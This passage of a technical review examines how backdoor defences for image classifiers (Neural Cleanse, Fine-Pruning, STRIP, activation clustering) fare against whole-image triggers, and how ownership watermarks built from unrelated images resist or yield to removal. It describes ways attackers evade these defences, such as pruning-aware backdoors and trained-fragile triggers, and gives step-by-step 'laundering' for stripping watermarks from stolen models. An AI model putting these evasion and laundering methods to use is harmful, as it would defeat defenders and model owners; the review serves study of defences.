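1 − 0.977⁴³ ≈ 63%

With ten labels, it is about 21%. The observed rates of 60% and 30%, each based on ten models, are not far from these figures. The assumptions are crude, because mask sizes cannot be negative and labels in the same model are not independent. They also imply that a clean model with 1,283 labels would almost certainly produce a false alarm, yet Wang and colleagues had such a model that stayed below the threshold. Still, chance alone could plausibly produce as many wrong flags as Harikumar and colleagues observed. Running the test on their clean models would have settled the question with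 little extra work.

### Neural Cleanse in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Neural Cleanse as a standard comparison. Abad and colleagues tested it and two other detectors on ten poisoned models, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-100. The detectors generally caught successful attacks with the *BadNets* patch and with AdvDoor, which adds a specially computed pattern to the host image. They missed successful attacks with Narcissus, in which the attacker adds a pattern to images of the target class and leaves their correct labels in place. Results varied with the network and the dataset. All three attacks need a host image, so these tests provide no evidence about whole-image triggers.

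*Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents an attack on pretrained image models, also uses Neural Cleanse as one of its tests. Its version runs 300 optimisation steps per class and adds a small penalty for masks that are not smooth, but it still treats the classes with the smallest masks as the most suspicious. Some later inversion methods search for a change in the network's activations instead of the image's pixels. These methods don't need a small mask, but they may still need a host image. Neural Cleanse has also been tested on unrelated images that a model's owner plants as a watermark.

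## Fine-Pruning and STRIP: removing idle neurons and blending inputs

Neural Cleanse misses large triggers because it searches for small ones. Fine-Pruning and STRIP, the other two defences that Harikumar and colleagues tested, do not reconstruct the trigger, so its size should matter less.

### How Fine-Pruning works

Fine-Pruning builds on the finding in *BadNets* that some neurons become active only when the trigger is in the picture. In *Fine-Pruning*, Kang Liu (not the Liu of *Neural Trojans*), Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) found such neurons in backdoored face-recognition and speech-recognition networks too. They reasoned that a network usually has more neurons than its task needs, and that the backdoor uses some of the spare ones. If so, a defender can disable the backdoor by removing the neurons that stay inactive on clean images.

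The defender runs clean images through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer applies small filters across the whole image, and a "neuron" here means all the outputs of one filter. The defender then removes neurons one at a time, from the lowest average up, measures accuracy on clean images after each removal, and stops when accuracy falls below a chosen limit.

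Liu and colleagues observed roughly three phases of pruning. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean images nor triggers, so nothing changes. The next ones respond only to the trigger, and removing them makes the attack fail while clean accuracy holds. After that, pruning removes neurons needed to classify ordinary images, and clean accuracy drops. The defender has no trigger images with which to detect the second phase, so the drop in clean accuracy is the only signal to stop.

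The second half of the method is fine-tuning, in which the pruned network is trained a little further on clean images. This restores some of the lost accuracy and also affects any remaining backdoor. Fine-tuning an unpruned network often leaves the backdoor in place, because a neuron that outputs zero on every clean image does not affect the loss, so training does not change its weights. Once pruning has removed those neurons, any remaining backdoor has to use neurons that clean images also activate, which fine-tuning does change.

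Liu and colleagues also designed an attack to defeat pruning. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its idle neurons and trains the backdoor into the smaller network. The attacker then puts the idle neurons back, adjusted so that they stay idle. A defender who prunes the least active neurons removes only the neurons that were put back. In the face-recognition network, the backdoor kept working during pruning until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

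The full method reduced attack success rates much more. The triggers were sunglasses on a face, a noise pattern in a speech recording and a Post-it note on a traffic sign.

| Task | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
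| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points under the full method. The attack success rate for traffic signs stayed higher partly because Liu and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success for that attack, whereas the speech and face attacks had to produce particular labels.

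### Pruning in the 2021 experiment

Harikumar and colleagues describe Fine-Pruning as removing the least active neurons, and they plot the model's accuracy and the attack's success as pruning proceeds. They do not mention fine-tuning, so they appear to have tested only the pruning half of the method. They ran this test on PreAct-ResNet18 rather than their default network, ResNet-34.

Pruning did not reduce the attack's success on the training triggers. Success on new triggers fell slightly, and only after pruning had removed most of the neurons in the layer. For the CIFAR-10 model with automobiles as triggers for "truck", success on new triggers rose.

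Liu and colleagues also removed most of a layer. In their three networks, the backdoor failed only once between 68% and 82% of the neurons were gone, and clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point. In the 2021 results, the backdoor did not fail even after most of the layer was removed. It is harder to judge how useful those pruned models still were, because Harikumar and colleagues plot clean accuracy but do not discuss it.

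The backdoor may contribute little to the rise for automobiles. Pruning could remove features that distinguish vehicles, so even a clean model without an automobile class might classify more automobiles as trucks afterwards. Pruning such a model would test this.

The test also lacks a stamped patch on the same network for comparison. Harikumar and colleagues report that the attack by Chen and colleagues, which uses a single fixed picture, resisted Fine-Pruning equally well, so the result does not require a varied set of cats. But without a patch that pruning did remove, the resistance could be due to the whole-image trigger, the network or the missing fine-tuning.

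### Whether natural images share neurons with ordinary classes

One possible explanation is that a cat activates many of the same neurons as a traffic sign, because the network's filters respond to shapes, textures and colours, which photographs of cats also contain. A network trained to label 50 cats "stop" may therefore not need a new "cat" neuron. It could rely on an unusual combination of existing neurons, or on how strongly they respond. A sticker is a small mark on a sign that already activates the ordinary neurons, so the network may be more likely to dedicate some neurons to detecting it.

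The overlap should be even greater in the left-out-class attack, since automobiles and trucks both have wheels and windows. If the backdoor uses shared neurons, they will have high average activations on clean images, so pruning will remove them last.

The 2021 experiment did not test this explanation. One could test it directly by comparing the last convolutional layer's activations on cats and on clean signs, as Liu and colleagues did for their triggers. Their pruning-aware attack at least shows that a backdoor can share neurons with the normal task, and that pruning alone then fails.

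That attack also makes it more important that the 2021 test left out fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone reduced the attack's success rate to zero on faces and by more than half on traffic signs, because clean images could change the shared neurons. The same might happen when the trigger is a picture of a cat. But training on clean traffic signs does not directly correct a network that labels a cat as a stop sign. Guo, Kong and Liu retrained on clean images and only partly weakened a similar attack, which suggests that such triggers can be hard to remove. They did not prune the network, so their result does not settle what the full method would do. Researchers have also tried Fine-Pruning on ownership watermarks, some of which are unrelated images.

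### How STRIP works

A sticker that works on any traffic sign is useful to an attacker, but *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to detect it. If the sticker overrides whatever sign it is on, it should still do so when the defender blends that sign with another picture. Blending a sign without the sticker should make the model's prediction uncertain.

STRIP makes *N* copies of each incoming picture and blends each copy with a different clean image, chosen at random. Gao and colleagues usually set *N* to 100. The model then gives a probability *yᵢ* to each class *i* for each blend, and STRIP measures how spread out these probabilities are by their entropy:

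*Hₙ* = −Σ *yᵢ* log₂ *yᵢ*

The sum runs over all the classes. The entropy is zero if the model gives one class a probability of 1. It is highest when all classes are equally likely, which for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 gives log₂ 10, or about 3.32. The score for the incoming picture is the average over the blends:

*H* = (1/*N*) Σ *Hₙ*

A low score suggests a trigger. To set the threshold, the defender calculates the score for many clean images, fits a normal distribution to the results and finds the value that cuts off the lowest 1%. In one of Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, which puts the threshold at about

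0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27

STRIP needs only the model's output probabilities, and the defender never needs to see a trigger. However, STRIP will reject about 1% of ordinary images.

### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a classifier distinguishes three signs and has a backdoor whose target class is "stop". STRIP blends each input in equal parts with two clean images, a yield sign and a speed-limit sign, and uses a threshold of 0.5.

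| Input | Blended with | Stop | Yield | Speed limit | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit sign with a trigger sticker | Yield | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Speed-limit sign with a trigger sticker | Speed limit | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Cat used as a whole-image trigger | Yield | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 1.34 |
| Cat used as a whole-image trigger | Speed limit | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
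| Ordinary stop sign | Yield | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| Ordinary stop sign | Speed limit | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.22 |

The average is 0.16 for the sign with the sticker, so STRIP rejects it. The sticker is fainter after blending but still determines the label. The cat averages 1.32 and the ordinary stop sign 1.23, so STRIP accepts both. Each blended cat picture is half traffic sign, so the network's predictions for it are as uncertain as those for two blended signs.

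The formula scores each blend separately and does not check whether the predicted label changes between blends, although Gao and colleagues describe their measure as the randomness of the predicted classes. If the model were 98% sure of "yield" for the first cat blend and 98% sure of "speed limit" for the second, the average would again be 0.16, and STRIP would reject the cat. Dilution therefore helps a whole-image trigger pass STRIP only if the model is unsure about the blends, as it usually is about blends of ordinary pictures.

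### Results on triggers added to a host

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, using 2,000 clean and 2,000 trigger inputs in each test. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean inputs, STRIP caught every trigger input on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Its highest miss rate was 1.85%, on digits with a small square as the trigger. On GTSRB, ten blends per picture were enough, and the check added about 6 milliseconds to the 4.6 the model took to classify the picture.

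The STRIP paper also reports a test of a trigger that covered the whole host image, a picture of the cartoon character Hello Kitty at 70% transparency. The attack success rate was 99.98%, and every input with the trigger had lower entropy than every clean input. So covering the whole image is not enough for a trigger to get past STRIP. This trigger differed from a picture of a cat because the network had trained on blends of Hello Kitty with ordinary pictures, so it learned to respond to a faint Hello Kitty over any background.

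Gao and colleagues state that STRIP can detect a trigger only if it works on any input image. They built a backdoor that worked on only seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and concluded that STRIP was ineffective against such triggers. The entropies of clean and trigger inputs still looked different, but a defender with only clean images would not know where to set the threshold between them. Their definition of an attack, in which the attacker stamps the trigger on an ordinary input, also excludes a cat image that replaces the input altogether.

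An attacker can also train a stamped trigger to be fragile. Gao and colleagues did this by blending trigger images with clean ones, giving the blends random labels and adding them to the training data. The entropies of clean and trigger inputs then became similar, but the extra training pushed the entropy of clean inputs above 3.0, close to the maximum. A defender would see from this that something was wrong. A whole-image trigger may be fragile without the extra training, and clean inputs would then not show this unusually high entropy.

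### Results on whole-image triggers

Harikumar and colleagues set the threshold in the same way, at 1% of clean inputs, and measured the share of trigger images that STRIP accepted as clean.

| Trigger | Models per dataset | Accepted on GTSRB | Accepted on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images | 10 | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| Images of a left-out class | 1 | 100% | 92% |
| Single fixed picture (Chen and colleagues, 2017) | 1 | 40% | 60% |

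A threshold at this level should accept about 99% of clean images, so the 99.2% on CIFAR-10 means that STRIP rejected traffic signs used as triggers no more often than it would reject ordinary pictures. On GTSRB it rejected 9% of the cats and trucks, which is more than the roughly 1% expected of clean images but too few to be much use for screening. The acceptance rate across the ten GTSRB models had a mean of 91.0% and a standard deviation of 11.32 percentage points. Since no model can exceed 100%, a spread that wide means that STRIP rejected more than a fifth of the triggers in at least one of them.

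Harikumar and colleagues do not say how many trigger images they used to calculate these percentages, and the number may be small. They report a standard deviation of 2.4 points across the ten CIFAR-10 models, which is exactly what nine models at 100% and one at 92% would give. A rate of 92% is 23 images out of 25, and each CIFAR-10 model had 25 training triggers, so they may have scored only those images, although a set of 50 or 100 would also fit. If they did use the training triggers, the test was probably hard for the attack, because a network should recognise a memorised picture in a blend more easily than a new one.

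Blending may not dilute every whole picture equally. Chen and colleagues' attack also uses a complete image as its trigger, yet STRIP caught 60% of the trigger inputs on GTSRB and 40% on CIFAR-10. A network that has learned one picture very thoroughly may still recognise it at half strength, whereas one that has learned a loose category from a few dozen examples may not. This explanation is tentative because it rests on one model per dataset. STRIP accepted the rest of the trigger inputs, so an attacker who can try several times will soon get through.

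Harikumar and colleagues did not run STRIP on a stamped patch, but *NCCR* (2025) is a fair substitute because it also uses ResNet-34 and the same two datasets. There, STRIP scored 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on GTSRB at detecting the *BadNets* patch, where 1 is perfect. A weak classifier probably doesn't explain the 2021 failures either, because Gao and colleagues' backdoored CIFAR-10 models were about 87% accurate on clean images, the same as Harikumar and colleagues'.

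*NCCR* reports weaker results for STRIP against faint triggers that cover the whole host, so the perfect result on Hello Kitty does not carry over to every trigger of that type. STRIP scored 0.74 on CIFAR-10 and 0.71 on GTSRB against blended triggers, and between 0.63 and 0.68 against two others that spread a pattern or a reflection across the picture.

### Both defences in recent evaluations

Abad and colleagues found that STRIP and Fine-Pruning were the second and third most common baselines for new defences, although they did not rerun either.

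Dunnett and colleagues compared 16 ways of repairing a model in 122,236 experiments, using eight attacks, three datasets and four network designs. No newer pruning method improved on the median results of Fine-Pruning, which they ran with its fine-tuning step, but the attack still worked in a long tail of cases. A defender without trigger images cannot tell whether a particular repair is one of these cases. All eight attacks add something to a host image or distort it, so the comparison does not fill the gap left by the 2021 test.

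Even a plain white square can get past both defences if its effect depends on something else in the picture. In *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023) trained models whose trigger worked only alongside a harmless feature that many classes share, such as a smile in face recognition. None of the 11 defences they tried, including Fine-Pruning, STRIP and Neural Cleanse, was robust. One plausible reason STRIP fails is that blending weakens the smile even when the square survives.

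In most recent tests, STRIP catches triggers that survive blending and misses the rest. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) tests weakened triggers, which lose their effect as the blending gets stronger, so inputs carrying them end up with entropies like those of clean inputs. Researchers have also adapted STRIP to other kinds of model. In *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), which covers models that label every pixel of a picture, the entropies of clean and poisoned inputs overlapped heavily. *IDEA* (2026) covers AI agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. There, STRIP caught 93.7% of the inputs with a stamped patch, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, but no more than 16.9% of those with any other kind of trigger.

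## Ownership watermarks made from unrelated images

Harikumar and colleagues tested defences only on models they had built themselves. Model owners, however, had been using whole, unrelated images as backdoor triggers since 2018 to watermark their classifiers. A company that sells a trained model may later have to prove that a competitor is running a stolen copy. To prepare, it can train the model to give chosen labels to a secret set of these trigger images, called key images. In a dispute, the owner sends the key images to the competitor's service and counts how many get the chosen labels. A model trained independently should match only a few.

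Someone who steals a model may want to remove its watermark, so researchers have tested backdoor defences against these watermarks. The results are independent evidence about host-free triggers, because they come from other teams working with different images and networks, and mostly predate the 2021 attack. They cover removing such a backdoor much more than detecting one.

### Two watermarks from 2018

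In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) used 100 abstract pictures as key images and gave each a random label, such as "automobile". During training they added two key images to every batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images, so each key image appeared about ten times per pass through the data. Like Harikumar and colleagues' attacker, the owner controls the training and can repeat the triggers as often as necessary.

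The watermarked networks gave all 100 key images the chosen labels on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Clean accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 it was 93.81% with the watermark and 93.42% without, and on ImageNet it was 66.51% with and 66.64% without. Networks without the watermark matched 7% of the labels on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and none on ImageNet, roughly as expected for random labels.

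Adi and colleagues then trained the watermarked networks further on clean images to test whether the mark would last. When they had included the key images in training from the start, the mark survived all four kinds of fine-tuning. It was weaker when they had added it to a finished network, and on CIFAR-100 one kind of fine-tuning removed most of it. If attackers' backdoors behave the same way, a backdoor planted by a dishonest supplier who trains the model from scratch will be harder to remove than one added to a downloaded model, as in the "trigger-free" attack of 2024.

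In the same year, Zhang, Gu and colleagues proposed three other watermarks. Two of them alter ordinary pictures, one by stamping a word onto them and the other by adding noise across them. The third uses unrelated images that all receive one label, such as handwritten "1"s labelled "airplane" in a CIFAR-10 model. This is very close to the 2021 attack, in which stop signs were the trigger for a single CIFAR-10 class.

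### The laundering study

Aiken, Kim and Woo (2020), in *Neural Network Laundering*, rebuilt both teams' watermarks and looked for a way to remove them without knowing the key images, as a thief would have to. As part of this, they ran Neural Cleanse's search for small triggers on CIFAR-10 models with each of Zhang and colleagues' three marks.

For the stamped word, the search gave the expected results. For the noise and the unrelated images, it was hard to identify the marked class, "airplane", with the outlier test. The noise is added to a host image and the handwritten "1" is used alone, but both cover the whole picture, so the trigger's size probably caused the difficulty. Harikumar and colleagues' result for a single fixed picture supports this explanation.

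Aiken and colleagues also say that Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning both leave an unrelated-image watermark "largely untouched", because neither method allows for a trigger with no correct label. Neural Cleanse's repair, for example, relies on correctly labelled pictures, and CIFAR-10 has no correct label for a handwritten "1".

These statements agree with what Harikumar and colleagues reported a year later, but are weak evidence on their own, because Aiken and colleagues show the reconstructed patterns without anomaly indices and give no success rates after either repair. They were also arguing that thieves needed the new method they proposed.

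That method, laundering, has three steps:

1. The thief runs Neural Cleanse's search for every class, but skips the outlier test and simply assumes that the model has a watermark.
2. The thief adds the reconstructed patterns to clean images, finds the neurons that respond much more strongly when a pattern is present, and sets their weights to zero.
3. The thief retrains the network on clean images and on images with the patterns, correctly labelled. To deal with unrelated key images, the thief also includes the reconstructed masks as pictures in their own right, labelled as the class that seems least likely to be the marked one.

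The table gives the results after one round, with the stamped word for comparison. The second column shows the number of clean images the thief had as a share of the original training set.

| Watermark | Clean images | Clean accuracy, before and after | Owner's label given, before and after | Owner's label given by a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter "m" labelled "0", digit model | 0.6% | 99.92%, 98.33% | 99.71%, 15% | 20% |
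| Handwritten "1" labelled "airplane", CIFAR-10 | 0.6% | 89.77%, 85.34% | 99.94%, 16% | 52% |
| Abstract images added to a finished CIFAR-10 model | 10.8% | 91.55%, 88.25% | 100%, 7% | 12% |
| Abstract images trained in from the start, CIFAR-10 | 10.8% | 91.85%, 84.73% | 100%, 7% | 12% |
| Stamped word, CIFAR-10 | 0.6% | 90.24%, 87.65% | 100%, 1.4% | 5% |

Laundering brought every whole-image mark below the rate for a clean model. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points for digits and by 3.3 to 7.1 points for CIFAR-10, compared with 2.6 points for the stamped word. A thief with little data might accept that loss, but it would be large for an owner who only suspects a backdoor.

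Laundering removes the owner's control over the label, but the model must still assign some label to the handwritten "1", so the 16% left for that image does not mean that part of the backdoor survived. With a stamped word, the rate can fall almost to zero, because a model that stops responding to the word can give the picture underneath its true label. A handwritten "1" has no true label among the model's classes. In their discussion, Aiken and colleagues report that the laundered model classified it as an airplane 23% of the time, a ship 52% and a truck 21%. (Their results table has 16% for airplane, so the figures may come from different runs.)

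The 52% rate is the highest that Aiken and colleagues saw while training a clean model, and the rate varied widely between passes through the data. With a single target class, a trigger image can therefore "succeed" half the time without a backdoor, which can mislead anyone measuring such backdoors. Random labels spread over ten classes avoid this problem, as the 12% for abstract images shows.

### What pruning did to the same marks

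It is unclear how much the reconstructed patterns contribute to laundering's success. Even for the stamped word, the recovered pattern looked nothing like the original. Aiken and colleagues suspect that it still resembled the features the network had learned, but damaging the network and then retraining it may weaken a watermark whatever the pattern looks like.

Pruning tests by Zhang and colleagues, which Aiken and colleagues quote for comparison, give some support to this second explanation. Pruning 90% of a CIFAR-10 network, without any reconstruction, cut accuracy on the unrelated-image mark from 99.86% to 10.93% and clean accuracy from 78.12% to 62.15%. The stamped word survived the same pruning at 99.47%, with a similar loss of clean accuracy. In the digit model, the unrelated-image mark also survived, at 99.9%.

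A whole-image trigger does not always survive more pruning than a stamped one. The CIFAR-10 result would make sense if the handwritten "1" shared neurons with ordinary classes. A defender who stopped when accuracy began to fall, as Fine-Pruning requires, might never prune enough to remove the trigger. But the evidence comes from only one model per dataset, and the digit model behaved differently.

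### A larger comparison of removal methods

*SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) tested 11 watermarks against 29 removal methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Two of the watermarks use host-free triggers: Adi and colleagues' set of abstract images, and Zhang and colleagues' unrelated-image scheme, which here uses handwritten characters that all receive the same label.

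They measured removal and did not test whether a defence could tell a watermarked model from a clean one. A method succeeded if it cost no more than five points of clean accuracy and pushed the share of matching labels below a threshold that clean models rarely reach. For the abstract images on CIFAR-10, the threshold was 15.04%. Simple probability gives nearly the same figure. With 100 images and ten labels, a clean model should match 10 by chance, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3, and it has about a 5% chance of exceeding

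10 + 1.645 × 3 ≈ 15

The results below are for four of the methods.

| Removal method | Unrelated images, CIFAR-10 | Unrelated images, ImageNet | Abstract images, CIFAR-10 | Abstract images, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, then retraining | Survived | Survived | Survived | Survived |
| Shrinking all weights, then fine-tuning | Survived | Survived | Removed | Removed |
| Training a new model on the old one's outputs | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
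| The same, starting from a model pretrained on other pictures | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |

Neural Cleanse also failed to remove a white square stamped onto host images, so its failure here is not specific to whole-image triggers. The owner in these experiments could choose the watermark's settings, and one option on CIFAR-10 was a 16-by-16-pixel square, a quarter of the picture. That is larger than the squares Neural Cleanse could find on traffic signs. Lukas and colleagues also ran Fine-Pruning but left it out of their table of results for individual methods.

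The methods in the last two rows copy the model instead of repairing it. The thief labels ordinary pictures with the old model and trains a new one on those labels. The key images are not among these pictures, so the new model has little chance to learn them. Across all 11 watermarks on CIFAR-10, the best removal method lowered accuracy by less than one point.

Copying a model might also protect a buyer from a whole-image backdoor that no scan can find, because the images used to copy a traffic-sign classifier, for example, would not include a trigger such as a cat. None of these experiments tested this on an attacker's backdoor, and copying takes a lot of data. On CIFAR-10, a thief needed about 5,000 unlabelled images when starting from a pretrained model and 20,000 when starting from scratch. On ImageNet, a thief needed at least 500,000 in either case.

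An earlier study suggests that copying may also remove whole-image watermarks less thoroughly. In *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) cut the rate for abstract images on CIFAR-10 from nearly 100% to 20%, compared with 8.1% for a stamped word and 3.4% for noise. Lukas was an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent.

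### Detecting a watermark

Shafieinejad and colleagues also built a watermark detector. They trained hundreds of small digit classifiers, some with a watermark and some without, and then trained another network to distinguish the two groups by their weights and average activations. It sorted all 33 test models correctly for the stamped-word watermark and was equally accurate for the noise watermark. They expect it to work for other backdoor-based watermarks but give no results for abstract images.

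The abstract-image watermark gives its 100 key images random labels, which spread them over all ten CIFAR-10 classes. No class should stand out, so Neural Cleanse could not be expected to detect the watermark, whatever the images showed. Only a watermark with a single label, like Zhang and colleagues', tests the same thing as the 2021 experiment. The only remaining evidence on detection is the comment by Aiken and colleagues that the outlier test did not work well.

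*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) points out that defences which reconstruct a trigger also assume a host image. It describes how a thief who adapts to the watermark can generate substitute key images. A similar search for complete images, instead of small additions, might work better against a backdoor that needs no host, although the target label would still have to stand out from the others.

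### A later test with patterned images

In *FedTracker*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2022) report the kind of success rates that Aiken and colleagues left out. They worked on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. The server that adds the watermark has no ordinary pictures, so it makes its own key images by producing ten versions of a pattern for each class, with random noise added.

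Shao and colleagues applied two repair methods, Neural Cleanse and the later FeatureRE, to eight CIFAR-10 models. Both methods rely on reconstructed triggers. Before the repairs, the models assigned the owner's labels to between 84% and 100% of the key images.

| Repair | Owner's label given afterwards | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 69% to 80% | 4.3 to 11.5 points |
| FeatureRE | 73% to 88% | 5.6 to 18.8 points |

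A backdoor that still works at least 69% of the time would satisfy most attackers, and the repaired models were noticeably worse at their ordinary task. Shao and colleagues suggest that the repairs failed because both repairs build their triggers from natural pictures, which have little in common with noise patterns. That explanation might not apply if the triggers were photographs of cats. Shao and colleagues also designed the watermark and wanted it to survive, and they did not run the same repairs on a stamped patch. Since every class had its own pattern, these models do not test the outlier method either.

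Pruning the units with the smallest weights left watermark accuracy above 80% in all but one of their tests, and in that test clean accuracy also fell by nearly 10 points. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, too, the watermark weakened only when clean accuracy fell.

### How far the comparison holds

Adi and colleagues use a fixed set of key images. Shafieinejad and colleagues point out that the owner tests this watermark with the same images used in training, so the network only has to memorise them. The 100% rates for abstract images are therefore comparable to the 100% that Harikumar and colleagues measured on their training triggers, not to the lower rates on new images.

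A shared category, such as cats, may be harder to remove than a list of memorised exceptions. In Lukas and colleagues' comparison, shrinking the weights removed the mark made from abstract images but not the one made from handwritten characters with a common label. On CIFAR-10, a thief could remove the abstract images almost instantly, but the handwritten characters were among the two slowest marks to remove. If this pattern holds generally, results for abstract images understate how well a backdoor triggered by cats would resist repair. However, the threshold for the handwritten characters was only 14.85%. Aiken and colleagues found that a clean model can reach 52% when all the key images share a label, so some of the marks that "survived" may have been ordinary misclassification.

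An owner can also accept a lower success rate from a trigger than an attacker can. Matches on 20 out of 100 trigger images can support a claim of ownership, because a clean model would rarely produce so many. An attacker wants the trigger to work when it is used. A repair that cut the success rate from 100% to 40% would therefore fail to remove the watermark but would still stop many attacks. A trigger listed as "survived" in Lukas and colleagues' table may work too rarely for an attacker, whereas the rates from Shao and colleagues would be high enough for either purpose.

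A thief has an easier job than a buyer, who must decide whether to trust the model at all. The thief can assume that the watermark exists, damage the model a little and keep whatever still works. Watermark research provides no evidence on how well STRIP works against these triggers. Shafieinejad and colleagues set aside defences that screen inputs, reasoning that the owner never releases the key images.

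## Activation clustering: looking for two groups within one class

Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning and the watermark-removal methods all start from a finished model. Activation clustering instead searches the training data for poisoned examples, so only a defender who has that data can use it. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, presented it as the first method of this kind that needs no trusted data. (This is Bryant Chen, not the Chen who devised the single-picture attack.)

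The method relies on a backdoored network using different features to reach the same label. Suppose the network labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it has a certain sticker on it. The network classifies real speed-limit signs by their usual features, but it classifies the altered stop sign by the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to show in the activations.

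A dishonest supplier who agreed to hand over the training data could leave out the trigger images. The method is therefore most useful against an attacker who only contributes data, but Harikumar and colleagues did not show that their attack works in that situation.

### Splitting each class in two

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
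3. Sort the examples by label, so that each class can be examined separately.
4. Reduce each example's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a technique that looks for directions in which the data vary independently of one another.
5. Divide each class into two groups with an algorithm called k-means.

K-means places two centres among the examples, assigns each example to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps. The goal is the division with the smallest total squared distance between the examples and their centres.

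Chen and colleagues found that detection on handwritten digits improved when they used only the last hidden layer. They reason that earlier layers respond to simple visual features, which reveal little about poisoning. They reduce each example's activations to ten numbers because distances become less informative when each example has thousands of values. Six or fourteen numbers worked about equally well.

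K-means always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether either group consists of trigger images.

### Three ways to judge the split

The quickest check is to compare the sizes of the two groups. Chen and colleagues found that clean classes tend to split fairly evenly, while a poisoned class splits into a small group of trigger images and a large group of the remaining images. A defender who believes an attacker has poisoned at most 20% of any class would suspect any group that makes up 20% or less of its class.

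The silhouette score measures how well two groups fit the data. For one example, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its own group and *b* its average distance to the members of the other group. Its score is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The score is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The score for a class is the average over its examples. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, above which the defender treats the smaller group as poisoned.

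The third check, which they call exclusionary reclassification, requires more training. The defender trains a new network without the suspicious group and then uses it to classify that group. Let *l* be the number of examples that get the label they had in the training data, and *p* the number that go to the most common other class. The retraining score is

*l* / *p*

The new network gives most real speed-limit signs their original label, so their score is high. It labels most stop signs with stickers as "stop", because it has not learned to associate the sticker with the speed-limit label, so their score is close to zero. By default, the method treats a group as poisoned if its score is below 1.

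Chen and colleagues compared the three measures on ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version.

| Measure | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the class in the smaller group | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Retraining score | 0 to 0.13 | 3.54 to 315.5 |

Chen and colleagues recommend the retraining score, which separated the poisoned and clean versions by a wide margin. The silhouette scores overlapped, and one class of traffic signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

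### Results on triggers added to a host

The main test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a small pattern of inverted pixels in the corner as the trigger. With 10% of each target class poisoned, the method correctly classified 99.97% of the examples as poisoned or clean. Results were almost the same with 15% and 33% poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels instead of the activations, with 10% poisoned, classified only 58.6% correctly, so the separation came mostly from what the network had learned.

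Chen and colleagues repeated the sticker attack from *BadNets* on LISA, a dataset of American traffic signs. Activation clustering sorted every example correctly with 15% and 33% of the class poisoned. They could not get the backdoor to work at 10% or less, so there was nothing to detect. They also poisoned a classifier of film reviews by adding a signature to positive reviews and labelling them negative. The method again made no mistakes with 10% of the negative class poisoned.

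Chen and colleagues tested whether the method would split a class by its natural subgroups instead of separating poisoned examples from clean ones. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s. The method still sorted 99.9% of the examples correctly.

All these triggers had to be added to another image. Chen and colleagues define a backdoor trigger as something applied to an example from a source class, and their retraining score depends on the retrained model classifying the trigger images as that source class.

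### The nearest tests on whole images

Harikumar and colleagues did not run activation clustering, and there appears to be no published test of it on triggers that are whole, unrelated images. The closest test is in *DAWN* (2019), which presents a watermark for models that customers use over the internet. The service deliberately gives wrong answers to a small share of queries. If a thief trains a copy on the service's answers, the copy also learns the wrong ones, and the owner can later check for them. The pictures given wrong answers are complete and unaltered, like host-free triggers, but unlike those triggers they come from the same distribution as the rest of the training data.

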